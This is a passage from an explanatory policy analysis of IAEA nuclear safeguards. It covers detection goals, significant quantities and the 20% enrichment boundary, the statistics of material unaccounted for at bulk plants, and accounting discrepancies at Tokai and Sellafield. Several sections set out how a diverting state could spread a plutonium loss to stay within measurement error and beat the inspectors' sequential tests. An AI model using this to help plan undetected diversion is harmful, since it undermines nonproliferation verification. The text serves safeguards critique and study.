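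The 2022 glossary reflects this change. In 2001, detection time meant the longest time that could pass between a diversion and its discovery. It now means the time available to detect one step on an acquisition path, such as the time from a diversion until the state completes the path. In one example from the glossary, the state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the plutonium to metal at a secret site. The path ends when the state has one significant quantity of metal.

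Analysts set technical objectives for detecting steps like these and give each objective a performance target. A target might be a certain probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The IAEA then chooses how often to inspect and how much to measure. It also considers six state-specific factors, including the state's technical capabilities, the quality of its national accounting system, and whether it permits inspections at short notice. The IAEA says this path analysis involves no judgement about the state's intentions.

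Two states with identical ponds of spent fuel could therefore receive different numbers of visits. If one had a reprocessing laboratory and the other had no experience of reprocessing, the second state's path to plutonium would be longer and inspectors could check its fuel less often. This is a sensible use of limited inspectors, but it depends on the analysts being right about what the state could have built in secret. If the second state had a hidden reprocessing plant, the IAEA would have reduced visits to the state that most needed them.

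It is also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could compare the old one-month goal with the number of inspections, but state-level approaches and annual plans are internal IAEA documents. Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency needs clear and transparent standards, because without them nobody could tell whether its safeguards were heading for failure.

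### Are the quantities too large?

Cochran and Christopher Paine proposed that the IAEA cut its values for direct-use material about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg for highly enriched uranium. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and Moore attributes the difference from the IAEA's value to the department's assumptions about the adversary. Other critics also object to how the values compare across materials. Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko argued in a 2016 article, which Moore cites, that the IAEA may pay too little attention to some materials while accounting for others more tightly than it needs to. In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff thought the value for low-enriched uranium was too small relative to the one for highly enriched uranium.

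Defenders of the current system can reply that these values are for planning inspections and that lower ones would be expensive. Moore estimates that reducing the plutonium value from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. He describes the IAEA as chronically underfunded, which makes any change politically difficult.

Moore's estimate is plausible for a plant that keeps producing plutonium, because the plant would produce 4 kg in half the time it takes to produce 8 kg. It fits a store less well. Under the 2001 rules, the interval between visits depends on the conversion time, so inspectors could still come once a month but would have to measure more on each visit. In the earlier example of 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, lowering the threshold to 4 kg would raise the number of measurements needed for a 90% chance of detection from 88 to 137. With a threshold of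 1 kg, a diverter would need to take only half the plutonium in one can, so inspectors would need 180 measurements, each precise enough to show that a can was half empty.

The planning argument also has limits. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits a 1990 critique by Marvin Miller, who thought it reasonable to treat the detection goals as performance criteria. He believed that the credibility of international safeguards depended on meeting the goals, and that strict goals would also push countries to make their accounting systems good enough to deter theft by insiders.

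The critics have the better case on the wording of the definition. "Cannot be excluded" implies a low threshold, and 8 kg of plutonium seems too high when the US government uses a figure half as large. Moore accepts that there is arguably a "hole" in the system if a state can divert enough for a weapon without detection under the current values.

Lowering the threshold to 4 kg would improve detection most in stores of sealed cans, where inspectors can find a small loss if they measure enough cans. It would help less at a large reprocessing plant, where measurement error can already hide more than 8 kg, because a lower threshold would not make the measurements more accurate. In 1978 the commission's staff doubted that the IAEA could meet the plutonium goal in any country with a plant that reprocessed 100 tonnes of fuel or more a year.

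### The line at 20%

A separate problem is that the significant quantity and the timeliness goal change abruptly at 20% enrichment, the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. At 20%, a significant quantity is 125 kg of uranium and the classic timeliness goal is one month. At 19.9%, they are 377 kg and one year, although the two materials are almost identical.

The boundary began as an American export rule. Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* traces it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. Hafstad wanted to supply research reactors abroad without supplying material for weapons. He considered uranium enriched to up to 10% safe in any quantity, but accepted 10 to 20% only with a cap on the total each country could hold, because he thought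 a weapon made from it was possible in theory but would require "the utmost ingenuity". A limit of 20% also let the reactors perform almost as well as American ones.

The United States abandoned the limit in 1958 and began exporting weapon-grade uranium. When it started converting reactors back to low-enriched fuel in 1978, it restored the 20% limit but not the cap. The IAEA classes everything below 20% as material that cannot go into a weapon without further enrichment. Brown and Glaser note that this is not entirely consistent with Hafstad's analysis.

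In a 1977 cable, the State Department preferred a line at 10% but would have accepted 20%. It opposed a separate category for the range in between. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff saw no stated reason for 10% and favoured 20%, which matched American domestic rules.

For decades this mattered little to nuclear power, because most reactors use fuel enriched to below 5%. But many designs for small reactors would use uranium enriched to between 10 and 20%, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium or HALEU. In 2024 five scientists, including Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published an article about HALEU in the journal *Science*. According to the group's *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024), the scientists found that states or terrorists could use HALEU directly in weapons. The American Nuclear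 Society, a professional body, disputed the article in its *Open letter to Science*.

Both sides nevertheless recommended an official assessment of the risk, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In January 2025 the agency's head said it was finalising plans to commission one from the National Academies, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, reported in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). That November, Lyman used the declassified papers to argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) for an urgent international review of small reactors that need such fuel.

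Even without settling how usable HALEU is, the IAEA could make the boundary less abrupt. The model agreement already has a sliding scale for uranium above 1% enrichment. It measures the uranium in "effective kilograms", which are its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A significant quantity of uranium is 3 effective kilograms at 4% enrichment and about 15 at 19.9%. The second therefore counts about five times as much on this scale, yet both are one significant quantity and have a timeliness goal of one year.

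### Does the warning come in time?

By the IAEA's estimate, a state that removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish making weapon parts by day 10, and one that removed a plutonium compound could finish by day 21. Inspectors would return around day 30. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the IAEA's goal for detection time equals the longest estimated conversion time, so a state that worked faster would also finish before the loss was due to be detected.

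Cochran concludes that the IAEA cannot give timely warning for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He considers even an interval of 7 to 10 days too short, because IAEA staff would need time to write a report, the Board of Governors to refer the case to the Security Council, and other governments to apply pressure. He also notes that limited resources and resistance from member states made inspections less frequent than the goals required. He therefore argues that states without nuclear weapons should not have a significant quantity of separated direct-use material, any enrichment plants, or any reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger.

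A 1977 cable from American officials called for surveillance that could reveal within a week any removal of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, with full physical inventories only every few months. Cameras and electronic seals that send data to the IAEA can now shorten the delay in detection at some plants if the state permits it. Short-notice inspections also help, because a state cannot plan a removal for the day after a visit if it doesn't know when the next one will be.

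The short conversion times also assume that the state has already secretly built everything else it needs for a weapon. Those preparations could take years, and intelligence agencies or the IAEA might notice them before any declared material went missing. But that warning would come from the search for undeclared activity rather than from material accountancy.

So monthly inspections alone cannot ensure a warning before a well-prepared state has its weapon parts ready. They can still make it likely that other governments learn of the diversion within weeks. A state that wanted one weapon quickly might accept that risk, but a state that needed to divert material for several years to build an arsenal would be much less willing to.

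## What statistical tests can and cannot detect

The size of the loss a state could hide in a bulk plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) depends mainly on sigma MUF, the standard deviation of MUF expected from measurement error alone. The annual balance can reliably reveal a loss of about two significant quantities at an ordinary uranium fuel plant, but at a large reprocessing plant the loss may have to exceed thirty significant quantities to be reliably detected.

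### How measurement errors add up

A random error changes with each measurement. If a scale reads slightly high for one cylinder and slightly low for the next, the errors partly cancel in the total. A systematic error, such as one caused by calibrating the scale with an inaccurate reference weight, stays the same over a series of measurements, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it.

Suppose the fuel plant in the earlier example receives its 400,000 kg of uranium in 250 cylinders of 1,600 kg each. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the uncertainties that a typical plant should be able to achieve. For a platform scale, the standard deviations for random and systematic error are each 0.05%, or 0.8 kg per cylinder. The total random error grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so over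 250 cylinders it comes to 0.8 × √250, or about 13 kg. The total systematic error grows in proportion to the number of measurements, so it comes to 0.8 × 250, or 200 kg, which alone is more than the plant's 150 kg MUF.

In general, if a plant measures n batches of m kg each, with a relative random error r and a relative systematic error s, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is:

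variance = n(rm)² + (nsm)²

To obtain sigma MUF, analysts calculate the variance of each of the four parts of the balance, add the variances and take the square root. They also have to allow for errors that the parts share. If the plant used one scale for both incoming uranium and finished fuel, and it always read 0.05% too high, the error would inflate both totals and mostly cancel out in MUF.

*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) calculates these errors for a model reprocessing plant that handled about 15 tonnes of plutonium in 300 working days. It assumes a 1% random error and a 1% systematic error in measuring each batch of dissolved fuel entering the plant. Without recalibration, sigma MUF for the whole period was 154 kg. The paper's figures imply that random errors alone would have produced only about 6 kg. Recalibrating every instrument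 after each five-day period would have reduced sigma MUF to about 21 kg, because the 60 unrelated systematic errors would partly cancel. A real plant would gain less if it recalibrated its instruments against the same inaccurate reference standard each time.

For a quick estimate of sigma MUF, analysts can multiply the amount of material a plant handles between stocktakes by a standard percentage. The IAEA glossary gives these values:

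| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty in closing the balance |
|---|---:|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap store | 4% |
| Separate waste store | 25% |

The IAEA based these figures on operating experience in the 1970s and has not revised them since. Some modern plants should do better. The figures for scrap and waste are high because uneven mixtures are hard to measure, which is one reason why plants that let scrap pile up have trouble with their accounts.

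### Testing a MUF

At the fuel plant, 0.3% of 400,000 kg gives a sigma MUF of 1,200 kg of uranium, containing 48 kg of uranium-235. The MUF of 150 kg is an eighth of sigma, and measurement error alone would produce a bigger discrepancy in most years.

To decide whether a MUF is large enough to investigate, analysts assume that no material is missing and that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. They then choose a false-alarm rate, the chance that measurement error alone will trigger an alarm. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 sigma, because a normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. The fuel plant's threshold would be about 1,970 kg.

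If somebody has taken material, MUF will vary around the amount taken instead of around zero. A loss of exactly 1.645 sigma would therefore trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to reduce MUF as to increase it. For a 95% chance of detection, the average MUF has to be another 1.645 sigma above the threshold. The loss must therefore be:

1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma = 3.29 sigma

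This is why the rule is that a loss must be about 3.3 sigma for inspectors to detect it reliably. At the fuel plant, that is about 3,950 kg of uranium, or 2.1 significant quantities. A loss of one significant quantity, 1,875 kg of uranium at this enrichment, would trigger an alarm about 47% of the time. A MUF of 150 kg therefore gives no grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

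An alarm does not prove that material was lost. Suppose somebody had taken 3.29 sigma of material in one of every 100 balances. Among 10,000 balances, the test would produce 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Sigma also leaves out mistakes, such as a mistyped weight or a forgotten drum, so a large MUF may come from poor bookkeeping. Inspectors have to check the records and remeasure material before drawing a conclusion. Avenhaus and colleagues noted in 1985 that there was no generally accepted procedure for doing this.

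The result also depends on an honest estimate of sigma. An operator who exaggerated the plant's measurement errors would raise the threshold and make a loss easier to hide. The IAEA therefore estimates the errors itself, using past differences between operators' and inspectors' measurements of the same items, and compares sigma MUF with the standard percentages.

### A large reprocessing plant

A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would process about 800 tonnes of spent fuel. If sigma MUF is 1% of the plutonium separated, it is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The table shows the chance of an alarm at this plant and at the fuel plant with a 5% false-alarm rate.

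| True loss | Uranium at the fuel plant (kg) | Plutonium at the reprocessing plant (kg) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 sigma | 600 | 40 | 13% |
| 1 sigma | 1,200 | 80 | 26% |
| 2 sigma | 2,400 | 160 | 64% |
| 3 sigma | 3,600 | 240 | 91% |
| 3.29 sigma | 3,950 | 263 | 95% |

The annual balance can reliably reveal a loss of plutonium only if the loss is at least about 263 kg (33 significant quantities). If a state took 8 kg, enough for a bomb, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%, so in practice the test can't distinguish that year from one in which it took none.

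Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made essentially the same calculation in 1990 for Japan's planned plant at Rokkasho. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, a 2005 paper by Edwin Lyman, gives his result as 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Miller also used an uncertainty of 1% and annual stocktakes, so his slightly lower figure implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

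According to Lyman, the IAEA had already acknowledged that it could not meet the goal of detecting one significant quantity at such plants. It adopted a looser "accountancy verification goal", based on the smallest loss that material accountancy could be expected to detect, using the same formula of 3.29 sigma. The IAEA dropped the term from its Safeguards Criteria in 1991, but this did not make the measurements more accurate. Lyman writes that some people saw the change as a move towards stricter standards, but that it could also have been a way to conceal how poor conventional accountancy was.

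Lyman also argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms in exchange for a better chance of detection, as airport security does. This would help only modestly at a plant of this size. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, which the IAEA's glossary gives as an example of a suitable rate, a loss would have to reach 318 kg for a 95% chance of detection. At a rate of 20%, it would still have to reach about 199 kg, or 25 significant quantities. The chance of an alarm after a loss of 8 kg would then be 23%, barely above the 20% chance when nothing is missing.

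The plant's size is a large part of the problem. With an uncertainty of 1%, a 3.29-sigma loss equals 8 kg when the plant handles 243 kg of plutonium between stocktakes. About 24 tonnes of spent fuel contain that much plutonium, so a pilot plant might meet the goal but an industrial one wouldn't. To meet it with a single annual balance, the 8,000 kg plant would have to reduce its overall uncertainty to about 0.03%.

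Combining several years of accounts has limited benefit. If each year's error were independent, sigma for ten years would be 80 × √10, or 253 kg, and a state could take about 83 kg a year before detection became 95% likely. If the same systematic error lasted all ten years, sigma would be 800 kg and the extra years wouldn't help.

### Closing the balance more often

Less plutonium passes through the plant in a month than in a year, so a monthly balance has a smaller sigma. But a plant can't stop and clean out its equipment every month without losing much of its production. Near-real-time accountancy avoids this by estimating the inventory while the plant runs. The operator continuously updates records of what is in each tank and piece of equipment, with the uncertainty of each figure, and makes them available to the IAEA. If the operator can't measure the material inside a piece of equipment,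 it estimates the amount by a documented method.

The hypothetical monthly figures below are for the 8,000 kg plant. The "no loss" column includes a systematic error of about 5 kg a month, or 0.75% of the plutonium handled, and random errors of about 2 kg. In each of the other columns, somebody takes 24 kg over the year.

| Month | MUF with no loss (kg) | 24 kg taken in July | 6 kg a month taken from July to October | 2 kg taken every month |
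|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| February | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| March | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| April | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| May | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| June | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| July | 5 | 29 | 11 | 7 |
| August | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| September | 6 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| October | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| November | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| December | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Whole year | 60 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

The annual balance is 84 kg in all three cases of theft, well below the alarm threshold of 132 kg. The abrupt loss in July is obvious in the monthly figures, but the loss of 2 kg every month isn't, because it looks exactly like a systematic error of 7 kg a month instead of 5 kg. An error of either size is consistent with measurements that are accurate to about 1%.

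The loss of 6 kg a month is harder to spot than the July theft because no single month is extreme, but several high months in a row are suspicious. Sequential tests are designed to detect such runs. The simplest uses cumulative MUF, the running total since the start of the record, and raises an alarm if it passes a threshold set for that date. Another is Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and manufacturers use for quality control. After each balance, the analyst updates a score:

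new score = old score + MUF − k

If the result is negative, the analyst resets the score to zero, because otherwise a run of low months could offset a later loss. A score above a limit h triggers an alarm. Suppose k is 8 kg, the usual 5 kg plus an allowance of 3 kg, and h is 9 kg. With no loss, the score stays at zero all year. With 6 kg a month missing, it reaches 3 in July, 4 in August, 8 in September and 10 in October, which triggers an alarm.

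Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If analysts run twelve independent tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. To keep the annual chance at 5%, they would have to lower each test's rate to about 0.4%, which would make each test less sensitive. Running many different tests on the same data causes the same problem.

Successive balances aren't fully independent, either. If the operator overestimates what is in the tanks at the end of June, June's MUF will be too low and July's too high by the same amount, because June's closing inventory is July's opening inventory. Systematic errors also link balances months apart. Some tests therefore subtract from each MUF the amount analysts would expect from earlier balances, and look for changes in what remains.

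### When the diverter knows the test

A state planning a diversion could study the inspectors' tests and choose the pattern of loss that was hardest to detect. Avenhaus and colleagues analysed this as a game in which the diverter decides how to spread a fixed total loss over the balance periods, and the inspector chooses a test with a fixed false-alarm rate. The inspector wants the test with the highest minimum chance of detection across all the patterns the diverter could choose.

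The solution, credited to a 1981 paper by Avenhaus and Jaech, is to ignore the intermediate balances and test the total MUF for the whole period. If the inspector gave some months more weight than others, the diverter could take more in the months that counted less. With equal weights, 24 kg adds 24 kg to the total however the diverter spreads it. For any known pattern of loss, the most powerful test is a weighted sum of the monthly MUFs. The diverter's best response is the one pattern for which those weights are all equal, because then even an inspector who knows the pattern can't do better than testing the total.

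Near-real-time accountancy therefore can't increase the chance of detection that inspectors can guarantee, unless it also makes the measurements more accurate. But it can detect many other patterns of loss, and sooner. Avenhaus and colleagues tested this on their model plant by calculating the chance of detecting a 50 kg loss over 60 five-day balance periods, with a total false-alarm rate of 5%.

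| How the diverter takes 50 kg | Chance of detection |
|---|---:|
| In two blocks of six periods each | Over 99% |
| Evenly over 40 consecutive periods | 96% to over 99%, depending on when it starts |
| Evenly over all 60 periods | About 9% |

When the loss came in blocks, Page's test on adjusted balances raised an alarm on average within about five balance periods of the start. The test would also usually detect a loss of 1.25 kg in each of 40 consecutive periods, because MUF shifts when the thefts start or stop. But if the diverter took 0.83 kg in every one of the 60 periods, MUF would not shift, and the adjustment would remove the steady loss along with the steady measurement error. The test would then detect the loss only about 5% of the time, no more often than it raises false alarms. A loss spread evenly over all 60 periods would have to total about 500 kg before even the best possible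 test had close to a 95% chance of detecting it.

A slow loss is hardest to detect if it has been going on since the records began. A state that started diverting material later would have to disguise the change, perhaps by timing it to coincide with a recalibration. This makes diversion harder, but probably less so than in the model, because Avenhaus and colleagues assumed that the plant ran steadily, that its systematic errors never changed and that analysts knew the relationships between the errors exactly. They said that the effect of getting those relationships wrong needed further study.

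No single test was best for every pattern of loss. Avenhaus and colleagues suggested running two together, one on cumulative MUF for steady losses and one on adjusted balances for losses that start or stop, with the false-alarm rate divided between them. Checking cumulative MUF after every balance, instead of only at the end, slightly reduced the chance of detecting the evenly spread 500 kg loss, from about 95% to 90%. Waiting for more data still delays the alarm. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, which compares average detection times at an industrial-scale plant, concludes that inspectors cannot have both the most sensitive and the most timely detection.

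All these calculations assume that the operator reports honest measurements. A diverter could let part of the loss appear in MUF and hide the rest by falsifying data. Inspectors can counter this with the MUF-D statistic, which corrects MUF for the differences between the operator's measurements and their own. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* says that, under certain assumptions, the best procedure for a single balance period is based on this statistic, and it extends the analysis to a sequence of periods.

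### Better measurements and other safeguards

The most direct way to detect smaller losses is to measure more accurately. The IAEA's current target values suggest how much better a modern plant could do than the 1% figure from the 1970s. The IAEA derives most of these targets from more than 30 years of paired measurements by operators and inspectors, and experts then review them. The targets are not regulatory requirements. Random and systematic errors are listed separately because analysts need both to calculate the uncertainty of a total.

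| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Volume of solution in an accountancy tank at a new, large plant | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Density of the solution | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Sampling of dissolved spent fuel | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Plutonium content of that sample, by the more accurate mass spectrometry method | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Weight on an electronic balance | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Plutonium content of a product sample, by the same method | 0.15% | 0.1% |

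For the 8,000 kg plant, the four systematic errors in measuring dissolved fuel combine to about 0.3%, or 24 kg a year. The systematic errors in weighing and analysing the plutonium product combine to about 0.1%, or 8 kg. Random errors almost disappear over hundreds of batches, so the overall sigma is about 26 kg. The smallest loss that could be reliably detected would then be about 85 kg, a third of the figure from the older standard but still more than ten significant quantities. This rough estimate assumes the systematic errors last all year and leaves out waste, hold-up and material still in process. Waste is particularly difficult to measure. The target for sampling highly radioactive liquid waste is 5% each for random and systematic error, and for dirty plutonium scrap the random sampling error alone is 10%. More frequent recalibration could reduce sigma further if the new errors were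 independent of the old ones.

Besides evaluating MUF, the IAEA uses seals and cameras to supplement the accounts, as Avenhaus and Canty's *Compliance Quantified* (1996) notes, and inspectors check that a plant's construction matches the declared design. Even if the loss of 8 kg of plutonium fell within measurement error, somebody would still have to remove it from a heavily shielded plant, past cameras and radiation detectors, through a door or pipe that inspectors might be watching.

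This is a good answer to the claim that a state could take 263 kg from such a plant without much risk, but it is less convincing as evidence that inspectors would detect a loss of 8 kg. Cameras and detectors are most useful on routes that their designers thought to cover, and the chance that they would miss a removal is much harder to calculate than the chance that a MUF test would miss one. If they fail, remeasuring the plutonium at a plant of this size could not show whether 8 kg was missing.

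## What happened to the accounts at large plants

Much of the public record on plutonium accounts at large plants comes from Tokai in Japan and Sellafield in north-west England. Both sites have reported discrepancies of tens of kilograms, and one at Tokai reached 206 kg. Where investigators found an explanation, the plutonium was usually still on site, stuck in equipment, mixed into waste or lying on the floor of a sealed room.

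Tokai and Sellafield had different inspectorates. Japan has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the IAEA checked the accounts at Tokai alongside the Japanese government. The United Kingdom is a nuclear-weapon state and is not required to have one. However, a minister told Parliament that the UK's civil material came under Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, and under a three-way agreement between the UK, Euratom and the IAEA (Hansard, 2004). Since the UK left Euratom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has run the domestic inspections. Sellafield is therefore good evidence about measurement at a big plant, but weaker evidence about how the IAEA would treat a state it suspected.

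### Plutonium stuck in glove boxes at Tokai

One plant at Tokai made reactor fuel containing plutonium. Technicians handled the material inside 17 glove boxes (sealed chambers with built-in gloves), and some of it stuck to the equipment. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, officials had estimated in the mid-1980s that about 1.5 kg would stick in each box, or 25 kg altogether. By 1994, three of the boxes held about 43 kg between them, nearly ten times the estimate for those three. The other 14 held about 29 kg, which was 40% more than expected.

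Japanese officials confirmed a total of about 70 kg of plutonium on 10 May 1994, under pressure from an American campaign group, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). Yukiya Amano, a Japanese official who later headed the IAEA, said the work had produced more hold-up than expected.

Hold-up mostly accumulates, unlike random measurement error. The operator records slightly more plutonium entering the boxes than leaving them, and the gap grows until someone measures the dust or cleans it out.

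Plutonium stuck in equipment can go unmeasured for years. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, compiled by the Japanese campaign group CNIC, lists an apparent gain of 11.8 kg in the fuel fabrication accounts for 2004. Most of it was old plutonium stuck in glove boxes. Suitable instruments had become available, so after discussions between Japan and the IAEA, the operator measured the material, added it to the account and then reclassified it as retained waste. A gain in one year can therefore reverse a loss from many years earlier.

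### The 206 kg difference at the Tokai reprocessing plant

Tokai's reprocessing plant began dissolving spent fuel in 1977. By September 2002, it had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the power stations had calculated for the fuel they sent. This was a shipper/receiver difference, not MUF. Tokai made the first measurement in a tank that held the dissolved fuel, so any plutonium that left the process before that tank never entered the plant's measured balance.

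That is what had happened to about half of it. In MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), Japan's science ministry gave this breakdown:

| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) | How investigators established it |
|---|---:|---|
| Sludge and filter washings that bypassed the measuring tank and went to waste | 106 | Analysis of the waste |
| Radioactive decay before 1994, between leaving the power station and measurement at Tokai | 29 | Calculation |
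| Residue on chopped-up fuel cladding | 12 | A new neutron detector |
| Remaining difference | 59 | |

Analysts found 94 kg of plutonium in the liquid waste tanks and another 17 kg in waste the operator had already sent to be turned into glass, for a total of 110 kg after rounding. About 4 kg had passed through the measuring tank in the normal way, which left 106 kg to explain the difference. The operator worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States on a detector to find the residue on the cladding by counting neutrons from the discarded metal.

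The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry blamed a computational error. That fits the 29 kg of decay well, but most of the explained shortfall was plutonium in places where nobody had measured it properly. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* says that the IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 but did not agree with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste until 1996. The corrected accounts followed seven years later. The ministry conceded that this had taken too long and promised to respond faster.

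The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities. The ministry considered it reasonable given the errors in the measurements and reactor calculations, and the IAEA confirmed the corrected figures. The measurements alone could not have ruled out diversion. Both the ministry and the IAEA also relied on seals, cameras and inspections when they concluded that none had occurred.

### The leak at THORP

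The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield opened in 1994 to reprocess fuel from British and foreign reactors. As at Tokai, the operator measured dissolved fuel in special tanks before separating the plutonium. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) describes how the operator hung these tanks from weighing devices in the roof of a heavily shielded room, or cell. Jets inside each tank mixed the liquid so that a small sample would represent the whole.

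Late in construction, engineers removed the blocks that stopped the tanks from swinging, because they were worried about earthquakes. From 1996, operators also began mixing the liquid for longer, sometimes in partly filled tanks, to see whether this would make the plutonium measurements more accurate. The extra movement eventually broke a feed pipe, so the effort to improve the accounts helped cause the leak.

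Nuclear Engineering International gives a timeline from the operator's own inquiry. The percentages in it are shipper/receiver differences for three campaigns, each a run of fuel through the plant. The normal range for these differences was plus or minus 0.45%.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July–August 2004 | The leak probably began, and the first campaign showed a difference of 0.59% |
| 28 August 2004 | A sample from the cell's drainage sump contained 50 g of uranium per litre, but the result did not reach managers |
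| 15 January 2005 | The leak suddenly worsened, raising the liquid level and temperature in the cell |
| 17 March 2005 | Staff noted a difference of 3% for the second campaign |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final figures for the other two campaigns showed differences of 3.9% and 9% |
| 20 April 2005 | A camera inspection found the liquid |

By then about 83,000 litres had escaped, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. Livens and Bodel give these figures in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, drawing on the safety regulator's investigation. The plutonium amounted to 20 significant quantities. All the liquid stayed inside the steel-lined cell, and the operator pumped it back into tanks.

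The accounts revealed the leak after the leak-detection equipment had failed. A level gauge in the sump was stuck and had produced so many false alarms that staff had stopped taking them seriously. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports more than 100 alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, of which operators investigated two. The August sample should have confirmed the leak, but a computer link was down, so the laboratory faxed the result and nobody entered it into the system until after the leak was discovered.

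However, the accounts were slow. Staff could take more than a month after a campaign to analyse the samples and complete the calculations. An independent check confirmed the 3% difference, but staff still suspected an arithmetic mistake. Preliminary figures for the third campaign looked normal, which seemed to support this suspicion. The operator's inquiry found that everyone it interviewed had believed a loss on this scale had to be a paperwork error. The camera inspection took place 34 days after the 3% result.

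In a state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA's traditional goal would be to detect the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium in irradiated material within three months. At THORP, a loss of 20 significant quantities took about nine months to detect. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a thief would also have had to get the liquid out of a shielded cell. But Euratom and the IAEA both had a continuous presence at the plant, with their own instruments and sampling arrangements, and Burrows and colleagues credit the discovery to checking fuel records against the operator's tank measurements.

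A court fined the operator £500,000, and the plant stayed shut until at least January 2007, when regulators gave permission to restart. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) warned the operator that its accounting and reporting at Sellafield, including THORP, broke Euratom rules, and required it to show that it had fixed both. The Commission did not find that any material had been lost or diverted. It repealed the decision in August 2009, as the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010) records.

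### Sellafield's annual figures

Two months before the camera found the leak, Sellafield was in the news for missing plutonium. The Irish Times' *'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK* reported that the site could not account for 29.6 kg in the 2003/04 financial year, before the leak began. The UK Atomic Energy Authority said the figure was within international standards for measurement accuracy. *Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant* (Ball, 2005) noted that there was no evidence of a loss but that the amount would be enough for seven bombs. It appeared on 17 February 2005, when THORP's pipe had been leaking heavily for a month. The Authority may well have been right about 2003/04, but the same habit of blaming measurement or arithmetic delayed the discovery of the leak at THORP.

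The UK publishes such figures every year. The table below draws on ten sets of annual accounts, from ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2012/13* to ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25*. A minus sign means an apparent loss, the opposite of the convention in the MUF formula.

| Financial year | Plutonium difference at Sellafield (kg) |
|---|---:|
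| 2012/13 | −5.5 |
| 2013/14 | −1.2 |
| 2014/15 | −1.7 |
| 2015/16 | −13.7 |
| 2016/17 | −38.2 |
| 2018/19 | −38.5 |
| 2019/20 | −2.1 |
| 2021/22 | −2.9 |
| 2022/23 | −25.2 |
| 2024/25 | +1.1 |

ONR said alongside the 2016/17 figures that there was no evidence of a leak, diversion or theft. ONR's *Nuclear materials balance* lists other protections against theft, such as restricted access and detectors at plant exits.

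Random measurement error is still a poor explanation for the whole series. Nine of the ten figures are losses, and the ten add up to an apparent loss of about 128 kg. If each year were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, nine or more losses in ten years would occur only about 1% of the time. The natural uranium accounts at Springfields, a British fuel factory, look much more like random error. In the four years from 2012/13, they showed a gain of 12.8 tonnes, a loss of 13.5, a gain of 22.2 and a loss of 7.4. At Sellafield, a persistent calibration error, growing hold-up or underestimated waste could all produce a run of losses. So could a slow theft, although the stolen material would have to get past the guards and exit detectors.

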